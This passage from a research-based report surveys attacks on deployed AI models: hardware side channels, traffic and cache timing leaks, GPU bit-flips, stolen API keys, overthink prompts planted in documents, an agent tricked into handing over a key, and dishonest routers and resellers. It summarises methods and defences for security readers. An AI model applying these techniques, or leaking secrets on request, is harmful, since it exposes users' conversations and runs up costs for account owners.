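The researchers chose 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression", and recorded 2,415 traces of the model producing each one. They converted the traces into images showing the strength of each frequency over time, and trained an image classifier to recognise the word. It identified 97.2% of the test traces correctly, and 89.0% when trained on only 250 traces per word.

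The attack was easier in the laboratory than it would be in someone's home. The researchers fixed the processor's speed at 1,500 MHz, whereas a processor normally varies its speed with the workload. A signal from the board marked the start and end of the relevant calculation. Every prompt used the same wording to ask the model to say "hello" and one of the words. The training and test traces also came from the same collection. Alhalawani and colleagues expect that an attacker could handle changing speeds and locate the calculation without the signal, but they didn't test this.

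The classifier can only output one of its 50 words. To identify other words, the researchers trained another network to estimate the model's 2,048 internal numbers from the trace. Because the model's weights are public, they could use these estimates to calculate a score for each token. This identified 94.3% of the words used in training. For 25 new words, the right token never ranked first, but it was in the top 100 of 128,256 candidates in 67% of cases. Even wrong guesses could reveal the topic of a conversation to an eavesdropper. In an earlier version of the test, the guesses for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient".

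The internal numbers also reflect the prompt. Another model, trained to reconstruct prompts from them, recovered the sensitive word in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. But every prompt asked the target model to repeat a word, so the word in the prompt was also the word in the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much of a long, ordinary question an attacker could recover.

### Getting back the hidden scores

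A device that returns only a label still calculates a score for each possible label. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023), in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, recovered these scores from a microcontroller that classified handwritten digits. To choose a label, its software loads the ten scores from memory one at a time and finds the largest. Each load produces an emission that depends on the score.

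To learn how the emissions varied with the scores, the researchers collected 1.9 million traces from a copy of the software modified to produce high and low scores equally often. After this preparation, they could recover all ten scores by running the device five times on the same image. This let them use ZOO, an evasion method that needs scores, against a device that didn't output any. At five runs per step, an attack of 10,000 steps takes at most 50,000 runs. An attacker doesn't have to repeat the preparation for another model on the same kind of chip and software.

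It isn't clear how much this helps in practice. The paper reports that 100% of the resulting images fooled the device, compared with 56.61% of those made on a substitute model, but the 100% follows from the method because ZOO works on the target itself and counts an image as finished only when it fools the target. ZOO sometimes found no such image within 10,000 steps, and its changes to the images were larger on average than those made with the substitute (7.54 against 5.80 in straight-line distance).

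The researchers didn't compare their attack with methods that use only labels, such as HopSkipJump, which can often find an untargeted adversarial example in a few thousand queries. Recovering scores is probably more useful for targeted attacks, where labels give much less guidance, or for extracting weights, where scores make a much larger difference.

### Making the chip miscalculate

Attackers can also interfere with the calculation. In fault injection, they briefly disturb the chip, for instance by changing its supply voltage or clock signal or firing a laser at it. Changing a single bit can have a large effect. In the usual eight-bit format for signed numbers, 3 is 00000011, and flipping the first bit turns it into −125. Coqueret and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which laser faults made a network on a device misclassify its input.

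Injecting a fault gives the attacker a wrong answer without altering the input. Someone with that much access to a door lock could often attack the lock itself more easily, so faults are a greater concern where the electronics are exposed but the decision matters elsewhere. Faults can also help an attacker extract the model. Kurian and colleagues suggest using them to switch off parts of a network and see which emissions change, though they didn't test this. Mohammadi and colleagues note that active attacks often leave detectable traces, whereas passive probing is hard to notice.

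### What protection costs

Encrypting the stored weights stops an attacker from copying the file, but the chip still emits signals once it has decrypted them. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *No TPU Left Behind*, point out that attackers have recovered models even from an AMD-Xilinx accelerator that keeps them inside encrypted hardware. Similarly, a trusted execution environment keeps other software away from the weights but doesn't by itself hide the physical effects of computing with them.

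Designers can instead make the emissions harder to interpret. Masking splits each secret number into random parts. A weight of 5 might become 12 and −7 in one run and −30 and 35 in the next. The chip works on the parts separately, so neither part alone reveals the weight. Shuffling changes the order of the calculations from run to run, so a given weight affects each trace at a different moment.

Both usually require new hardware. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) reviews the overhead of earlier designs and proposes a processor that shuffles a program's repeated steps in small blocks. It reports very little slowdown, but the processor was tested on the basic multiply-and-add operation rather than a complete network.

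For chips already on the market, Kurian and colleagues protect the model through training. They train several versions of each layer's weights, and the device picks one at random for each run. Each version works with any version of the other layers. The Edge TPU can't skip the versions it doesn't need, so for some layers it computes them all and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. This causes much of the defense's slowdown.

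| Protection | Tested on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masking a whole network (reviewed by Narkthong and Xu) | Reprogrammable chip | 3.5% more delay; a 5.9-fold increase in chip area |
| Shuffling instructions and adding dummy ones (reviewed by Narkthong and Xu) | General-purpose processor | 13.7% to 41.8% slower; 22.7% more chip area |
| Several versions of the weights (Kurian and colleagues) | Google Edge TPU | 2.6 to 5.6 times slower; accuracy at most 1.3 percentage points lower |

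Kurian and colleagues measured the defence's benefit with a standard leakage test, which compares emissions for one fixed input with emissions for random inputs and divides the difference by the noise. A score above 4.5 counts as a leak. With two versions of each layer in a small digit classifier, the second layer's score fell from 312 to 101. For a constant leak, the score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker would need about 9.5 times as many traces to reach the original score. The first layer's score barely fell, from 155 to 152, because that layer processes the input directly and the defence doesn't hide inputs.

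Using eight versions that differed much more from one another brought most of the second layer's signal below 4.5 and the first layer's peak to 42. But that test used only 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 before, and with 100,000 the first layer's score would be about 94. The researchers also didn't try to extract weights from the protected models, so the scores indicate that an attack would be harder but don't measure how much work it would take.

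Some less demanding measures also help. A metal case would block the signal Kraken picked up at a distance, though someone who owns the device can open the case. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues suggest starting each sum from the layer's bias, an added constant, instead of zero. With 16-bit numbers, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which multiplies the number of possibilities by up to 65,536. Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised customers to follow guidelines for preventing physical access. That advice is practical for a computer in a locked cabinet, but a company that sells cameras to the public can't follow it.

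## What leaks through a cloud service's traffic and shared hardware?

A cloud provider can keep its chips in a locked building, where an attacker can't physically probe them. But its answers cross networks that other people run, so someone watching the encrypted traffic can sometimes work out what a conversation is about. Its machines also serve many customers at once, so one customer can sometimes find out what another has sent.

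### Encryption hides the words but not their length

Web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. An internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network can record the encrypted messages but can't read them. However, the ciphers in common use add only a fixed number of bytes to each message:

encrypted size = original size + constant

Most chatbots stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user doesn't have to wait. Someone observing the traffic can therefore see the size and arrival time of every token. If the chatbot sent its whole reply in one message, the observer would learn only the total length.

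In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) reconstructed text from those sizes. In some chatbots, each message repeated the whole reply so far and added one token, so the increase in size from one message to the next gave the new token's length. For example, the reply "I need more details about your rash." has eight tokens, with lengths of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 characters, counting spaces.

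Many sentences fit any such list of lengths. Even "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing, can be completed in almost 800,000 ways. But chatbots repeat stock phrases, so Weiss and colleagues trained a language model on public GPT-4 replies to predict likely sentences from lists of lengths. For the reply about the rash, it produced "I need some details about your rash."

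Weiss and colleagues report reconstructing 27% of replies and identifying the topic of 53%. An earlier version of their paper gives a fuller breakdown, in which nearly identical figures apply only to the first sentence of each reply. Over whole replies, the attack found the topic 38% of the time and came close to the original wording about 5% of the time. The test for a correct topic was also generous. One reconstruction counted as a success even though it said alcohol harmed "sleep patterns" where the original said "liver function".

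ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude all leaked token lengths at the time. *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes how Cloudflare, which hosts models for other businesses, responded to the researchers' warning. The company began adding a string of random length to every message, a defence called padding.

### Recognising one topic among thousands

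An observer who only wants to know whether a conversation concerns a particular subject doesn't need to recover any words. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this on 28 commercial models:

1. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times.
2. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and added stray spaces to all the questions so that the services couldn't reuse earlier work.
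3. They recorded the size and timing of the encrypted replies.
4. They trained classifiers on most of the recordings and tested them on 20 versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

Each classifier's score is its precision, the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. Guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. For Google's Gemini models it scored 82% to 84%, and for Amazon's Nova models 71% to 78%.

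Real surveillance is harder because few people ask about any one subject. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could catch 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations without flagging any others.

That estimate depends on very little data. For several OpenAI models, the projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background recordings would produce this drop, so "100%" seems to mean no false alarms in a test of roughly that size. The true false-alarm rate could still be one in 800. At that rate, if an observer caught a fifth of the target conversations, less than 2% of the observer's alarms would be correct. Microsoft also cautions in *Whisper Leak*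 (2025), its post about the research, that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

The topic was also narrow. Most of the 100 questions have much the same answer, whereas conversations about political dissent, for example, would vary far more. However, the classifiers improved with more recordings, and an observer who watched one person for weeks could combine many weak clues.

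### What padding and batching leave behind

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which remained easier to attack than most models after the defences were in place.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in batches of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Fake messages worked better on some other models, but they typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Batching removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, though it made replies appear less smoothly.

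OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never answered. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk to its own service. The score of 92.9% doesn't rule this out, because almost half of the recordings in the test were about money laundering. In the earlier tests, the attack scored 93.4% against Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini without padding, but its projected precision was 2.3% if one conversation in 10,000 was a target and the observer tried to catch a tenth of the targets.

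OpenAI's padding is on by default, but customers who trust their network can turn this protection off to save bandwidth, according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a company reference page for programmers.

Padding between the model provider and its customer doesn't protect the customer's own users. A company that builds a medical chatbot on GPT, for instance, receives padded or batched replies on its server, unpacks them, and usually sends the text to the patient one token at a time. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common arrangements and found a full defence in only one, the chatbots that large providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. They then trained classifiers to sort conversations into ten medical or ten legal topics from the traffic alone.

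| Service | Tokens per message | Medical topics identified | Legal topics identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | One | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's programming interface | One to three | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's programming interface | Usually two | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| A chatbot built on GPT | One | 92.0% | 89.2% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues treat OpenAI's programming interface as unpadded, but OpenAI had introduced its fix by August 2025, so the third row may describe the service before the change. The problem in the fourth row is more lasting because the provider can't fix it.

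NetEcho also tries to recover whole conversations. The attacker first uses the same application to collect many conversations and their traffic. Given a victim's traffic, the attacker finds the most similar examples and has a language model write a conversation that fits the observed lengths. The attacker then sends that guess to the application and checks whether the resulting traffic matches the victim's more closely. Zhang and colleagues report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. But their prompts followed a fixed format, such as asking which disease on a list best matched some symptoms, which makes guessing much easier than in ordinary conversation.

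Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. From packet sizes and timing, a classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and which of six types of request was made 76.7% of the time. They also recorded teams of AI agents and identified which of ten tasks a team was doing up to 90.7% of the time. Watching a single agent revealed some information about the team's task.

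However, the models ran on the researchers' own server, and the right answer was always on the classifier's list. An observer of a commercial service would face a much longer list and noisier traffic.

### When a fast answer gives away somebody else's prompt

Services use several shortcuts to answer faster, and the time each one saves depends on the text. One is prompt caching. For each token in a prompt, a language model calculates lists of numbers that it needs for processing later tokens. The service can store these lists and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text. If someone has sent "The quick brown fox jumps", the service can reuse its work on the first four words for "The quick brown fox runs". It can't reuse any of that work for "A quick brown fox jumps", because the first word differs.

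A service returns the first token of its response sooner when it has already cached the beginning of the prompt. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can send a guess, time the response, and learn whether somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this kind of sharing. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. For comparison, the second account also sent new random prompts. The researchers collected 250 response times for the matching prompts and 250 for the new ones.

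The researchers compared response times for repeated and new prompts using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which needs no assumption about how the times vary. For every possible time limit, the test calculates the share of answers in each set that arrived within the limit, and it takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 70% of answers to repeated prompts arrived within half a second but only 30% of answers to new ones did, the difference at that limit would be 0.4. With 250 times in each set, a largest difference of about 0.3 met the researchers' threshold, a false-positive chance below one in 100 million.

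Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They found caching at eight, seven of which shared caches between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, they found this sharing in a model that turns text into numbers for search, but not in the chat models they tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation said. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper came out.

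The leak lets an attacker check a guess, but it's a poor way to discover unknown text. Detection worked well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and fell to chance as they got shorter. Gu and colleagues also tried to recover prompts one token at a time and failed. A single extra cached token barely changed the response time, and each attempt put the attacker's own guess into the cache, which spoiled repeat measurements.

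Laboratory attacks have done much better. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch reconstructed victims' prompts with a 100% success rate. But Gu and colleagues point out that EarlyBird ran without network delays, relied on advance knowledge of the kinds of prompt to expect, cleared the cache between measurements, and still took more than 200 measurements per token. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines the noise that other customers' requests add on a live service.

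Giving each customer a separate cache removes the leak. A service normally looks up a stored prompt using a code calculated from its text. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes including a different secret value for each customer in the calculation, so that identical text from two customers gets different codes. *Mirage* (2026) notes that strict separation loses the savings from reusing prompt beginnings common to several customers, and describes systems that share only the parts classified as harmless. Gu and colleagues expect the loss to be small, since strangers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning.

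Separate caches protect only people the provider can tell apart. A company whose chatbot serves thousands of people through one account looks like a single customer to the provider, so those people may still share a cache unless the company separates them itself.

A provider could instead delay its answers to cached prompts so that they take as long as answers to new prompts. Customers would lose the speed benefit of caching, but the provider would still save computing time. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) studies the limits of hiding cache hits between customers.

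### Drafts that arrive in bursts

Another shortcut, speculative decoding, uses a small, fast model to draft the next few tokens. The large model checks the whole draft at once, keeps the tokens before the first mistake, and adds the next token itself. If the small model drafts four tokens of a stock phrase, five tokens can leave the server together when all four are right, but only two when just the first is right. The sizes of these bursts therefore show which parts of the reply were easy to predict.

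DeepSeek's chatbot sends tokens in bursts because its model predicts several at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier using only the number of tokens in each burst, not the tokens' lengths, identified 73.3% of the medical topics and 54.5% of the legal ones. The same method did no better than chance on GPT-4o, whose traffic showed no such pattern.

The burst pattern identifies a user's question most reliably when users choose from a short list. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) describes an attack on a medical chatbot that answers a fixed set of questions. The attacker asks each question in advance, records the traffic pattern of the reply, and later compares a patient's traffic with the recordings. Some systems draft from a stored collection of text instead of a small model, and *Speedbumps* (2026) notes that the same researchers could extract information from that collection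 too.

Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) report an attack on real public services that uses both packet timing and packet size. Random padding hides the size of each message but not when it arrives. Sending equal-sized messages at a constant rate would hide both, but would waste bandwidth and slow the reply.

Turning off streaming hides the bursts, but an observer can still measure the total response time. McDonald and Bar Or cite an attack that uses this time to infer which language a user asked for in a translation. This can work because some languages need more tokens than others for the same text and so take longer to generate.

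### Other people's programs on the same chip

Cloud companies often rent parts of one machine to several customers. An attacker who gets a program onto the same processor as a model can learn more than network traffic reveals. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attacks in which the intruder's program repeatedly removes pieces of a shared mathematics library from the processor's fast memory and times how long each takes to reload. A piece loads quickly if the model has just used it, and the order in which the model uses the pieces reveals its layers. On shared graphics chips, delays when the chip switches between customers' programs have revealed similar details.

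Some graphics chips have let one program read data left behind by another. Each program on a graphics chip gets a small, fast working area called local memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) found that many chips did not clear this area before giving it to the next program. An attacker could repeatedly run a "listener" program that read the memory without writing to it first and saved the contents, which could include parts of a language model's reply to another user. Clearing the memory between programs stops this attack.

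A program can also corrupt memory that it isn't allowed to touch. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows, and accessing one row rapidly can disturb its neighbours until a bit flips. Researchers had long used this method, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computer memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to make it work on Nvidia graphics memory, and it reduced a model's accuracy by up to 80%. As with laser faults, a few flips are enough because a single bit can change a weight enormously.

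Later attacks used flipped bits to get access to the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) targets the tables that tell the chip which areas of memory each program may use. The researchers found 34 flips in six banks of memory on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and nine could redirect a table entry. Finding each usable flip took about three hours. After that, the attacker's program needed less than 20 seconds to gain read and write access to all of the chip's memory, including another program's weights and prompts.

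Error-correcting memory can defend against these attacks by repairing isolated flipped bits, but *GPUThor* (2026) reports a stronger attack that works on chips with this protection. These attacks target GDDR6 memory, while the largest data-centre chips mostly use another type, so the attacks don't show that the leading language-model services are exposed. The attacker also has to run a program on the victim's chip, which someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't do.

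Data can leak between customers' programs that share a cloud machine. *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* (Jungco, 2026) describes a test on Cloudflare's live service in which researchers used one program to extract a login token they had planted in another on the same machine. They used Spectre, which exploits the way processors execute instructions before knowing whether the program will need them. The attack extracted up to 12 bits per second. At that rate, stealing a 256-bit key would take about 20 seconds, but stealing a billion eight-bit weights would take 21 years. Cloudflare has since blocked the technique.

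### What isolation can and can't hide

The most direct protection is to give each customer a whole chip, so that other customers' programs can't run on the same chip as the model. This costs more because the chip sits idle whenever the customer has no work for it. It also doesn't protect users from one another when their requests run inside the same program, as when a chatbot serves many users from one copy of a model.

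Even when a customer rents a whole chip, the cloud company can still read the data. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, with prompts and weights encrypted outside it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combination of Intel and Nvidia systems that covers the main processor, the graphics memory and the links between them. The combination is meant to keep out the cloud company's staff and software, other customers, and anyone with physical access to the machine. The hardware also checks whether anyone has altered the data, which should limit the harm from flipped bits and leftover memory if the checks work as described.

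Customers can already rent such machines. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) mentions a Google Cloud service with Nvidia's H100 chip, and cites earlier tests in which moving data between the main processor and the graphics chip caused much of the slowdown. The Blackwell study reports that changes to software and settings removed most of the slowdown. But the protection also depends on the security of the main processor, as *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains, so a flaw there could expose the model even if the graphics chip's protections worked perfectly.

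Confidential computing doesn't change the size or timing of replies, and two customers served inside the same environment can still share a prompt cache. So a provider that uses it still has to pad messages and keep customers' caches separate.

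## How are accounts, billing and resale of model services abused?

Thieves can abuse a service even if it leaks nothing through its traffic or hardware. The service usually identifies a customer by an access key, and anyone who copies the key can run models at that customer's expense. Customers also can't see which model handles their requests, and some resellers charge for an expensive model but serve a cheap one.

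### How keys get out

An API key is a long random string that a provider issues to a customer. The customer's program sends it with every request. The provider uses the key to find the customer's account, checks that the account may use the model, and bills the account for the request. The provider usually asks for no password or second proof of identity, so a stolen key works from any computer.

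A program needs the key whenever it runs, so developers often write it into the code and later publish the code by mistake. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before, and 28.65 million new secrets for all kinds of service in public code on GitHub. Code that runs in a visitor's browser is just as public. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer describes how strangers ran up those charges in about 40 minutes through a prototype that nobody had used for months.

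API keys can also leak through logs. When someone pastes a key into a conversation with an AI agent, it becomes part of the text the model reads, and the agent's software may save that text in its log of the task. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests keeping the keys in a separate vault so that the model never sees them.

Some API keys were harmless when their owners published them. Google long told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secret, because they appear in web pages. But Gemini accepts the same keys once somebody enables it for the project. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon reports finding nearly 3,000 such keys on public websites. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), the owner of a family tyre shop in Brazil blames this change for a $14,000 bill.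 The charges came nine days before Google's deadline for restricting old keys.

Attackers can steal even a careful customer's key by breaking into a company that stores it. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 developer platforms that reported incidents between October and early November 2026. The public reports describe attackers targeting the settings where customers keep their keys. Wiz found no single flaw or group behind all the incidents.

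### What thieves do with a key

Wiz traced two companies' keys after one of these break-ins. Within 30 minutes, someone sent a single request that tested several organisations' keys at once. The first key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, it received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and roughly 90% of them succeeded. The second key turned up a week later in what looked like a resale pool, where one address made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. The two cases together cost over $100,000 at list prices.

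Security companies call this LLMjacking. Much of the stolen access goes to resellers, like the "transfer stations" that supply distillers. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes one reseller that pooled 55 DeepSeek keys, spreading the traffic so that each victim's bill stayed low enough to escape notice. In some 2026 cases, charges grew much faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports Google's findings on Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited access for about $60 a month. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

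The best-documented legal case is Microsoft's against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft says in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* that members collected customers' credentials from public sources, got around the safeguards on AI services, including Microsoft's own, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft gives no figure for the losses. A claim that the group may have stolen "millions" comes from an email that someone informing on its members sent to Microsoft's lawyers.

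In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, through an app whose login check had silently failed. The attacker got the key by asking the AI agent running in the app for it. Thieves used $600,000 of credits over three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The theft didn't stand out because METR's own experiments use so many tokens. METR also received no bill, because a developer had given it the credits for free, and it had no way to put a spending limit on the key.

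An attacker's only aim can be to run up the victim's bill. Shivam reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that the security firm CrowdStrike calls this "cost harvesting" and found it to be the most common harmful effect in its classification of AI attacks over the past year. Most of these figures come from companies that sell security services. They describe incidents serious enough to investigate, so they don't show what a typical leaked key costs.

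### Working out the bill

The cost depends far more on the model and the length of the text than on the number of calls. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists September 2026 prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. The examples below apply these prices, without discounts for cached text, to the roughly 720,000 successful calls made with the first key that Wiz traced. The call lengths are assumptions.

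| Model | Tokens in and out per call | Cost per call | 720,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 2,000 and 1,000 | $0.0007 | $504 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,000 and 1,000 | $0.028 | $20,160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50,000 and 1,000 | $0.22 | $158,400 |

The last row resembles a coding agent, which sends a long history with each request. At 24,000 calls an hour, this usage would cost $5,280 an hour. The tyre-shop owner says billing data took ten hours to appear, and by then a thief making calls at this rate would have run up $52,800 in charges. Wiz's two real cases cost roughly six cents per successful call, between the second and third rows. The Jet Night victim paid about $2 per call, which suggests very long texts or more expensive models.

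A spending cap limits the loss from a stolen key even when nobody notices the theft, and a separate key for each project limits what one leak exposes. A security executive recommends both in Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). OpenCode, a coding tool that stored its users' keys, described its October breach as a distillation attack, so campaigns that copy models through fraudulent accounts may also use stolen keys.

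### Inputs designed to waste computing

An attacker can also raise costs by sending "sponge examples", which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2021. These are inputs built to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) explains that a sponge image makes more of a network's internal values non-zero, so the hardware can skip fewer multiplications. An attacker without the weights can find such images with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random images, keeps those that use the most time or energy, and varies and combines them to make the next batch.

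Attackers can waste more computation with text because each token a model writes requires additional work. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the original experiments raised energy use and response time about 30-fold on language models whose internals the attackers could see. In a black-box test, a single input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

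Reasoning models are a natural target because they write out their working before they answer. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this working may be very long even for 2 + 3. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) shows two prompts that kept the public DeepSeek-R1 website reasoning, one for over ten minutes and the other for over thirteen, but two demonstrations don't establish an average slowdown. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes another attack, Deadlock, which prompts the model to write words such as "Wait" or "But" at the end of each step, starting another round of reasoning.

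Someone who sends such a prompt to a paid interface pays for the extra tokens, so the direct attack makes most sense against free or flat-rate services. To make someone else pay, the attacker can put the text where that person's model will read it. The OverThink attack of 2025 hides a decoy problem in such text, and the model works through it before answering the user's question. *CODE* (2026) plants documents in a collection that a chatbot searches. If a planted document caused 20,000 extra reasoning tokens per answer, each answer would cost 40 cents more at Opus 5.5's output price. A support chatbot that used the document in 5,000 answers a day would cost its owner an extra $2,000 daily.

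*ExtendAttack* (2025) lengthens the model's reasoning while trying to keep the final answer accurate, so the owner may not notice the attack from the answers. For a robot, the delay can matter more than the bill. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) uses text placed in the robot's view, and the strongest slowdowns come from combining a numerical scenario, an ethical conflict, an instruction to reason and a required format.

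There is less evidence of criminals using these methods than of stolen keys. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) recorded 290,887 interactions over 84 days with decoys that imitated servers running open models. Most were automated scanning, but some were attempts to exhaust the server's resources. Capping the length of each reply limits the damage from such attempts. A rate limit that counts only requests doesn't account for how long each one takes, so a thirteen-minute answer counts the same as a one-second answer.

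### The company in the middle

Many customers reach a model through a router, a service that offers several providers' models through one interface. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how routers work. The customer sends a request with a key that the router issued. The router chooses one of its own provider accounts, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and passes back the reply. Encryption protects both connections, but the router has to decrypt the traffic in between, so its operator can read every prompt and change every answer.

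Changing an answer is especially dangerous when the customer is running a coding agent. The model's reply may include an instruction to install a software package. If the router substitutes a malicious package, the agent installs it with the developer's permissions.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers bought through online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine (about 2%) inserted malicious code, and two attacked only when certain conditions were met. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one used a planted key to take cryptocurrency. Established companies may behave better than these cheap and free services.

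An honest router can pass on an attack if it buys access from a dishonest one. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys. These carried 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was already set to act without asking for approval. No provider signs its replies in a way that lets customers detect changes made along the route. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router in a trusted execution environment.

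### Paying for one model and getting another

A reseller can cheat customers by charging for GPT-6 Sol and serving GPT-6 Luna. Sol's output costs 20 times as much as Luna's, so the reseller keeps most of the difference.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 research papers. It tested 24 models sold by three of them with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. LLMmap did not identify 11 of the 24 (45.83%) as the model advertised. In a controlled check, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, so we would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24.

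The program is less reliable at identifying the substitute model. Two offerings sold as GPT-5 best matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the genuine GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A similarly small model scored 3.33% on that test in the same study, so the two offerings were probably not running GLM-4-9B.

A model can also pass the identity test but perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. Higher prices didn't reliably bring better service, though 24 offerings are too few to rule out a connection.

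### Which tests detect a swap?

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the available tests for detecting model swaps. The hardest swap to detect was to a quantised version of the same model, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that it costs less to run.

| Test | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | A different model family | A hidden instruction can change the answer; size and quantisation don't show |
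| Classifying its writing style | Different models (about 98% accuracy in earlier work) | About 50%, no better than guessing, for quantised versions |
| Standard exam questions | A much weaker model | Quantised versions score almost the same; a reseller can send known questions to the real model |
| Comparing many replies statistically | Some quantised large models | Missed the swap when only 20% of replies came from the quantised version |
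| Comparing token probabilities | Even small changes to the weights | Needs a reference copy of the model and a service that returns probabilities |
| Secure hardware that certifies the model | Any change to the certified model or software | The provider has to install it and take part |

The hardware check reduced total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. The main obstacle to using the check is that a dishonest reseller has no reason to offer it.

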